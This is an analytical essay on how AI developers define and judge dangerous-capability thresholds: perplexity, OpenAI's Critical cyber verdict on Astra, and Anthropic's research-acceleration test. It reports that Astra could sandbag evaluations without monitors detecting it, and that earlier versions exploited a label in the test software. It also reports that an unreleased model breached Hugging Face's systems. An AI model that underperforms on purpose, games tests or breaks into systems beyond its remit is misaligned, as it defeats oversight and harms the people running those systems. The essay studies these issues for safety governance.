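For the measurement, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity is e raised to the loss, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI measures it before the later stages of training, on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

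*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76. With natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next fragment of text was, on average, the same as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones.

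Perplexity falls between compute and capability. A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that it has an advantage over compute because it reflects better training methods as well as larger training runs. But it doesn't test any particular dangerous skill. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Someone who sets a limit at 0.70 therefore doesn't know what a model with that score will be able to do.

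Perplexity also leaves out later training. Mowshowitz observes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. The Rupture Brief reports a similar comparison by Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, who replied to OpenAI on 4 December. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that developers who faced a limit on the first stage of training would expand reinforcement learning instead, which might be more dangerous. A compute threshold like California's counts both stages, so it would at least include the extra training.

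Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company tests on its own code and divides text into fragments in its own way. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 200. Its average loss is 0.80 if the passage is divided into 250 fragments, but 1.00 if it is divided into 200 longer ones. A limit of 0.90 would apply to the model under the first division but not the second, even though its predictions are equally good. Developers could fix this part of the problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using a shared, secret set of texts, though they would still have to agree on the texts and on who would keep them secret.

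OpenAI wants limits set relative to people, but perplexity doesn't compare models with people, so someone would have to decide which score corresponds to how large a lead over human intelligence. The proposal also didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, especially one that came with data OpenAI had kept private for years. But the companies haven't agreed on a cutoff, and Kaplan's reply shows that they don't yet agree on perplexity as the measurement either.

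## Showing that a dangerous capability is present or absent

Even with a precisely worded trigger threshold, a company still has to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. It can wait to add safeguards until it has shown that a model has the dangerous capability (ruled the capability in), or it can add them unless it has shown that the model lacks the capability (ruled it out).

Suppose the invented test measured a dangerous skill and the trigger threshold were an average of 70 percent. The model scored 69.5 percent on 200 answers, with an interval of 62.8 to 75.5, so its developer can't show whether the true rate is above or below 70. A company that waits for proof of danger would release the model without extra safeguards, while a company that wants proof of safety would add them from the same data.

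Which policy is better depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, C the cost of unnecessary safeguards and H the net harm from leaving out necessary ones. Adding safeguards is better on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged, if p > C / (C + H). If H is 19 times C, the company should act as soon as p exceeds 5 percent. Waiting until it is 95 percent sure would make sense only if unnecessary safeguards cost 19 times as much as a missed danger. Nobody can estimate these costs precisely, but for weapons that could kill thousands of people, H is surely much larger than the cost of a delayed launch.

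*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, similarly argues that developers may choose to examine too many models closely rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test.

### Why it is harder to rule a capability out

A model that has broken into a well-defended system can do so, even if its other attempts failed. Evaluators still have to check for luck, cheating and memorised answers, but they can inspect the successful attack and run it again. To rule the capability out, evaluators must argue that the model would also fail with other prompts, better tools and more time, when they have only seen it fail under the conditions they tried.

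Evaluators who never see a model succeed may have tried too few times. A model that fails 20 independent attempts out of 20 could still have a success rate of almost 14 percent, and an attacker may need only one success. The evaluators may also have stopped each attempt too early. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes outside tests in which the model failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial network. But its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the result is only a lower bound on its ability.

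A small change to a task sometimes reveals more of a model's ability than the original version did. Anthropic gave its models a set of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable bugs. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet had recognised these bugs as promising but couldn't exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly.

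The test may also measure the wrong skill. Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that fails at thinking up new biological threats but helps an attacker in a way nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models that each fail when tested alone, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out. Because new tools can help a model pass a test it once failed, the report suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time.

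A model might fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in adversarial tests, Astra could sandbag without the company's monitors detecting it. In most of these tests, OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so the results don't show that it sandbags by choice, but they do make a low score less reassuring. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to elicit the model's abilities in a way that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to make a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored if it hadn't sandbagged.

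### Proxy tests as early warnings

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a real weapon, so companies test related skills. In what the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that would stop most attackers, such as practical laboratory work, and evaluators check whether the model can get a novice past it. If the step is necessary and the model doesn't help with it, the novice still can't carry out the attack. If the model helps, the developer can add precautionary safeguards or study the model more closely, for example by having novices attempt a harmless simulation of the whole process with and without it.

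How much a result proves depends on how hard the proxy task is compared with the real one. If the proxy is easier, failing it is good evidence that a model would fail at the real task, but passing it proves little. The reverse is true if the proxy is harder, and a pass is then alarming because it suggests the model could also do the real task.

OpenAI uses relatively easy proxies to look for its Critical level in biology. One asks a model to predict how small changes to a protein affect its function, and supplies about half of the laboratory measurements. OpenAI thinks a low score may indicate limited Critical capabilities because the task is more constrained than open-ended design. The table gives the best result for Astra, including a version trained not to refuse, where OpenAI reports one:

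| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered virus shells assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How changes affect a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry in a set of laboratory measurements | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Mutations in a bacterial virus and its host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of all four thresholds, which is somewhat reassuring. But OpenAI says the last three are difficult to set. It chose them after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. If the first threshold had been 0.50, Astra would have exceeded it.

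A proxy test that OpenAI has since retired shows how a failing score can give false reassurance. The model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and the pass threshold was 30 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, and Astra, the stronger model overall, scored zero. Each question had exactly one right answer, though the models weren't told this, so picking one candidate at random would be right 20 percent of the time. Astra's zero therefore probably reflects how it handled the unknown number of right answers more than what it knows about proteins. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of right answers from a label left in the test software.

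Proxies for the lower level, High, have the opposite problem. For one test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, OpenAI set the threshold at 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts with PhDs. Astra scored 48.4 percent, or 63.5 percent excluding refusals. OpenAI is considering retiring this test too, because it may be nearly saturated.

### Precautionary safeguards for biology

In May 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed its lighter protections only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds, so an inconclusive result led to stricter protections. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 that month. It had not established that the model had passed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for earlier models.

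OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the agent as High anyway. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had already outlined stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, as its models approached the High level.

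The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 still requires it to address whether a model has crossed each threshold. But the company now puts less emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on the overall risk once safeguards are in place. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had passed the lower biological threshold, and applied strong safeguards regardless. This seems reasonable, since a more definite answer would not have changed what the company did.

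Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not passed the higher threshold, for help with new weapons. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people with biology PhDs used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios. Every plan had critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce largely feasible ones.

The verdict also depended on how Anthropic interpreted its own wording. The company acknowledged that, read very literally, the text already applied to Mythos Preview and many other models, since they "significantly help" the relevant groups by making them more productive. It had meant a much larger change, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and said it would probably revise the text. The narrower reading fits the danger better, but a critic who applied the published wording literally could have used the same trial to reach the opposite verdict.

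In another dispute, a critic argued that the biology section of the system card for Claude Opus 5, a later Anthropic model, rested on too little testing. Opus 5 had matched or beaten Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test, and the company had not had time to run studies with human participants. Anthropic still judged Opus 5 to be probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, because it was weaker overall and an early version had done worse on one long biology task. The critic agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about risk but thought the company was too confident in them.

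The objection seems sound, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger at biology. However, it doesn't show that the release was unsafe. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a comparison with an earlier model can justify a release in two ways. The new model may be clearly less capable than one that was safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as one that was safe because of its safeguards, and be released with the same ones. The automated scores don't support the claim that Opus 5 was less capable, but they are compatible with releasing it under the same safeguards as Mythos 5.

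### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The exploit condition is that it can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human intervention. The strategy condition is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

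Several of these words can be read in more than one way. "Many" could mean three systems or fifty. "Hardened" could describe any product with its normal protections switched on, or only one that specialists have secured further. "All severity levels" could mean that a model must exploit both minor and serious flaws, or that serious ones are enough. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level "extremely high".

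In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. Its verdict changed over the next 25 days:

| Date | OpenAI's verdict on Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | cannot rule out Critical | paused Astra work that didn't meet stricter security rules, and monitored all use of Astra as an agent |
| 18 August | may have reached Critical | kept many Astra tasks paused until they met the new rules |
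| 1 September | meets Critical | limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities and prepared to release the model |

OpenAI had another reason to tighten security. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a different unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After the breach, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools because of the 7 August verdict.

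OpenAI therefore acted before it had confirmed that the model had the capability. If it had waited until 1 September, its staff would have spent more than three weeks training and using a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls. The framework supports acting early, because its development safeguards also apply to models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level.

The exact verdict still mattered, because the framework also calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On a strict reading, this doesn't apply while the company merely can't rule that level out. OpenAI paused some work in August and continued other work under stricter controls. By the time it announced that Astra met the threshold, it also considered the new safeguards sufficient for release, so it never stopped all development. In 2025, OpenAI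 had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra reached it.

### Whether two systems count as "many"

Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark that asks models to build attacks from 41 known flaws. This is the most striking score in OpenAI's evidence, but also the weakest. A flaw counted as fully solved if any of five attempts gained control of the program. OpenAI cautions that the score may be too high because Astra could have learned about old flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

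OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 serious flaws that became public only after its knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unreported flaws. These results are much better evidence of skill. But all the flaws in both benchmarks were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, so the benchmarks cover only one piece of software.

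The evidence closest to the exploit condition comes from tests on real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the products' source code and standard tools. They supervised the model for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. At their request, Astra adapted the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

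OpenAI also published results from the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The exploit condition requires success on "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two. If the experts had picked both at random, a model able to break into only 30 percent of such systems would still have a 9 percent chance of succeeding on both. OpenAI says it ran several evaluations of this kind, so readers also need to know how many targets Astra failed to break into. Irregular's results add variety, but Astra's failures on Irregular's fully hardened targets count against the claim if Irregular uses "hardened"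 in the same sense as the condition.

When OpenAI announced the verdict, it restated both conditions in full, but its opening summary of the threshold was looser. The summary changed "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step" and left out the phrase about severity levels. The browser test fits the looser version better, because the experts intervened to point Astra at the official release, though they didn't help with the attack.

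Read strictly, the published evidence doesn't show that Astra met the exploit condition. It may come closer for the strategy condition, because Astra worked from a general goal and devised its own attacks. But Astra had source code and a prepared laboratory in the two product tests, and compromising one machine is only part of a complete attack on an organisation.

OpenAI's verdict still seems right, and its framework explicitly allows a decision based on all the evidence. Browsers and operating systems have some of the best-defended code in wide use, so two successes against them are more informative than two against ordinary programs. Testing dozens more would take weeks of experts' time and produce a collection of working attacks that OpenAI would have to keep secret. A mistaken verdict of "meets" mainly causes delays and restrictions for the company, whereas a mistaken "does not meet"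 could put the capability in the hands of criminals.

The same freedom would have let OpenAI decide that two systems aren't "many". OpenAI could reduce this problem by setting a number in advance, such as three of five hardened products from different makers, within a stated budget of time and money. Experts would still have to choose the products, but outsiders could check the count.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the missing cyber trigger

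In April 2026, five months before the Astra verdict, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because of its hacking ability, although the company's scaling policy had no threshold for this. Anthropic had found that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and, in many cases, build working attacks on them with little human help. It gave access only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work.

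The evidence on Mythos Preview was mixed in much the same way as it later was for Astra. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. But the network had weak defences, and in a harder test the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment). Under OpenAI's framework, these findings would probably have led to a verdict of at least "cannot rule out Critical".

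Anthropic stated in a footnote that its decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The risk assessment under that policy covered known and new biological or chemical weapons, misaligned models, and AI that automates research, but not hacking. The omission was not new. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on an earlier revision, noted that the company had described cyber operations only as something that would "require significant investigation". Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most.

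Anthropic's decision shows that a company can restrict a model without a threshold that requires it to. Anthropic could base the decision on the model's abilities as a whole, without arguing over what counts as "many" systems. But its policy would also have allowed a general release, and had no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to judge when the restriction should end.

The missing trigger also affected the headline verdict. Anthropic concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low, but withheld the model from the public because of what the model could do to other people's computers. The two can be consistent because the verdict covered only the risks listed in the policy. A reader who saw only the verdict would not have learned about the danger that kept the model from public release.

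## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic's policy has a long, much-revised threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, though it has none for hacking. On 9 November 2026, the company judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met this threshold. The next day, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company itself had met it. Both statements can be true because they rely on different clauses.

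Automated research worries Anthropic because it could make all the other dangers covered by its policy develop very quickly. The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, where it expects models to be strongest and their effect easiest to measure.

### Replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

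Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets out two routes to the threshold. The replacement route requires that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. This is like requiring a pass in every subcategory of a test. A model that could take over nearly every research job but not the last few would fall short, however much it sped up the rest.

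The acceleration route covers that case. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or general gains in productivity. Finally, even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

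The doubling refers to what models can do, not to researchers' output. Anthropic defines it as AI making two years of progress, at the baseline pace, in one year. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so doubling the pace means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

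Researchers who become twice as productive won't necessarily make progress twice as fast, because they also need chips for their experiments and may run out of easy ideas. If the pace of progress grew with the square root of productivity, for instance, they would have to become four times as productive to double it.

The baseline is the hardest part to estimate, because it describes a world in which AI contributes little to research. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect in that world and the fastest pace it has recorded without significant help from AI. The recorded pace must have lasted at least three model generations, so one lucky release can't set the baseline.

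The word "expect" lets the company act on a forecast. Benchmark scores reflect research that is already finished, so a company that waits for them learns about an acceleration after it has begun. But the policy sets no date by which the doubling must happen. Under a literal reading, a company that expected the pace to double in 2030 would meet this clause today.

### Three wordings in five months

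Anthropic has rewritten the test twice since February. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) stated the test in a single sentence about what one model could do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) introduced the two routes, and version 3.4 tightened the second.

| Version | In force from | Baseline for the doubling | Further acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | progress from 2018 to 2024 | not mentioned |
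| 3.1 | 2 April | pace expected without significant AI contributions | "could" follow |
| 3.4 | 8 July | that pace and the fastest one recorded without them | "seems likely" to follow |

Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that readers could have taken version 3.0 to mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and that the company had meant progress. The page describes the April change as a clarification that didn't significantly alter the substance, but the policy's own changelog mentions "some substantive changes".

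The July change excluded cases where progress would have slowed without AI and AI tools merely kept it steady. Anthropic decided that these should not count because the trend might continue instead of speeding up. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing pace, and the company admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

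The effect of the second baseline is easiest to see with invented figures, in points per year on some index of capability:

| Situation | Actual pace | Expected without AI | Fastest earlier pace | Doubled under 3.1? | Doubled under 3.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 5 | 10 | yes | no |
| Spending on chips has jumped | 21 | 14 | 10 | no | no |
| AI drives the gain | 21 | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |

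Version 3.4 always uses the higher of the two baselines, so the newer test can never be easier to pass than the older one. Excluding the first situation makes sense if the only worry is runaway acceleration. But a company concerned about oversight would have reason to count it, because AI would be producing half of all progress and people might already find it hard to follow the work.

### What a small change in the baseline does

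Suppose a company's models now gain 20 points a year. That pace is double the baseline if the baseline was 9.5 points a year (a ratio of 2.11), but not if it was 10.5 (a ratio of 1.90). Over a baseline period of 19 months, these two estimates differ by only 1.6 points in total, so a small error in one early model's score could change the conclusion.

Choosing when the baseline period ends can matter more. Suppose models gained 10 points a year until a burst of new ideas raised the pace to 15 for three generations, and the pace is now 20. That is double the pace of the earlier period. But if AI contributed little to the burst, then 15 is the fastest pace reached without much help from AI, and the ratio is only 1.33. The more of a recent speed-up a company attributes to its human researchers, the higher the baseline becomes.

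The recent pace is uncertain too. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it published two estimates of how much growth had sped up, both based on the same scores on its own version of Epoch's benchmark index. If the new trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. If it began with Opus 4.6, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3. The estimates of the new pace differ because the later starting point leaves very little data.

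### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic and METR reached at least six conclusions about this capability during the year, and they turned on different parts of the test:

| When | Conclusion | What it turned on |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research | Full automation |
| April | Mythos Preview's gains came from human research | Cause |
| August | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | Size |
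| 5 November | METR: plausible that models had crossed the threshold by 15 July | Size and its uncertainty |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 has not met the threshold | A single model |
| 10 November | Anthropic has met the threshold | Expectation |

Anthropic based its February conclusion partly on a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026), reviewing the report, thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because it had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and problematic framing. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

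METR also objected that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The two routes can therefore give different results, because a survey could correctly show that no researcher is replaceable while the company's research runs much faster than before.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, such as its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

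In April, the jump would have been large enough to meet the doubling clause under the later starting point. After interviewing the people responsible for the gains it could identify, Anthropic attributed those gains to human research. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it was least able to substantiate in public. Outsiders could therefore roughly check the size of the acceleration but had to take the company's word for the cause.

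Anthropic gave its next verdict in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering models up to 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the public version as putting the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

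The private version was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, Anthropic considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

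METR has the stronger argument. The public statement was literally correct, but a reader told "less than 2" could reasonably have imagined 1.3. The figure was 1.5 percent below the cutoff, which is a clear case of an undecided result.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed". These positions are compatible, since something can be plausible and still less likely than not.

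### METR's estimate for October

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

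Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny relays two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding recent internal models to the data raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's policy refers to "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whether these are the company's own or the whole field's.

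METR's finding also applies only to well-specified tasks, which a short summary can easily omit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) cautions that it is unclear how well results on tasks with clear answers apply to more complex work.

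METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. That share would easily satisfy a clause that requires only a plausible and substantial contribution. But if the baseline is what Anthropic's pace would be today without AI, the rest of the acceleration raises that baseline and makes the doubling harder to reach.

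If the old pace is 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra 0.9, or 0.72. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so AI has raised it by a factor of 1.9 / 1.18, or about 1.6. With the same 80 percent share, the measured ratio would have to reach 2.67 before the pace was double what it would have been without AI. Both inputs are rough, so this calculation isn't conclusive, but it shows how much the result depends on whether the baseline is the old pace or the current pace without AI.

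Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the unredacted version. Her summary of the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, the baseline that gives the higher ratio here. Even with that baseline, the ratio is 1.9, slightly below 2. Treating METR's interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio is above 2, so the observed pace alone doesn't establish a crossing. The word "expect" makes a crossing much easier to argue for, because a ratio already at 1.9 and still rising would soon pass 2.

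Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, questions the cause of the acceleration instead. He thinks compute for experiments, rather than training compute, is a likely cause. If so, AI's share may be well below 80 percent. That would weaken forecasts of runaway progress, but the cause clause would probably still be met, because it requires only that a substantial role for AI be plausible.

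### Not this model, but the company

Four days after METR's reports, Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2. Zinner reports that the company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The model did not seem close to being able to replace Anthropic's researchers.

In the original version of its prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

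The acceleration route has allowed this since April, when version 3.1 introduced the words "observe or expect". Version 3.0 referred to what "a model could" do, so the announcement would have been harder to justify without naming a model. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. Zinner points out that METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions, so outsiders can't check the basis for the verdict.

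Under Anthropic's plans, reaching this threshold would not automatically halt development. The plans include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour and reports with outside review. The company would delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors but could not yet argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also delay if its competitors all had strong protections that it lacked.

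Some of these duties depend on a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. For example, the company must get a full external review of any significantly redacted risk report that covers such a model. On a literal reading, the verdict of 10 November might not trigger this duty, because it was based on future models and the latest released model had not crossed the threshold. The commitment about having a lead is broader, because it also covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If a company can meet a threshold based on what it expects of future models, it should also state which duties then begin. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

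### Fixed triggers or overall judgement

Anthropic has been moving away from fixed triggers since October 2024, when it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off an alarm too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. One early trigger, for a model's ability to copy itself and operate on its own, had been too sensitive. Anthropic later decided that the level it had chosen didn't call for stricter safeguards, and turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further study.

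Version 3 extended this approach from tests to safeguards because Anthropic had come to see specific lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

Anthropic's experience with an earlier research threshold supports the change. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly difficult to show that a model was below that threshold, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. It had therefore committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it judged that the model had crossed the threshold. The reports were useful even if nobody could agree on that judgment.

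The critics reply that a threshold can't bind a company that is able to reinterpret it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses the thresholds under the heading "The Rules Are Serious But Not Literal". He also complains that in the August report Anthropic in effect concedes several of his objections without changing its conclusions. The company's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

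The record partly supports the critics. Anthropic made the acceleration route harder to meet on 8 July, a week before the date to which the August assessment applied. That timing doesn't show bad faith, and the company published the change with its reasons. In November it declared the threshold met even though a narrower reading was available, which counts against the suspicion that it rewrites the test whenever a verdict would be inconvenient. But the declaration had little consequence for the company, because no automatic pause followed. It is unknown how Anthropic would interpret the wording if a pause depended on it.

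The reliability of an overall judgement also depends on who can check it. METR's access to the private report revealed the figure of 1.97, which the public version did not include. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its broader study, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. A fixed cutoff would not have removed that uncertainty, because someone would still have had to estimate the ratio to compare with it.

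Anthropic could still define parts of the test more precisely without making it rigid. It could publish the fastest pace it has recorded without significant help from AI, a historical figure that later results shouldn't change. It could specify a period for "expect", such as expecting a doubling within the next year. And it could use a lower cutoff to trigger the less burdensome measures, an option the policy mentions. If a factor of 1.5 had been enough to require a full external review, the estimates of 1.7, 1.9 and 1.97 would all have led to the same decision. METR's estimate for all developers, 1.4, would still have fallen short, so Anthropic would also have to specify whose progress counts.
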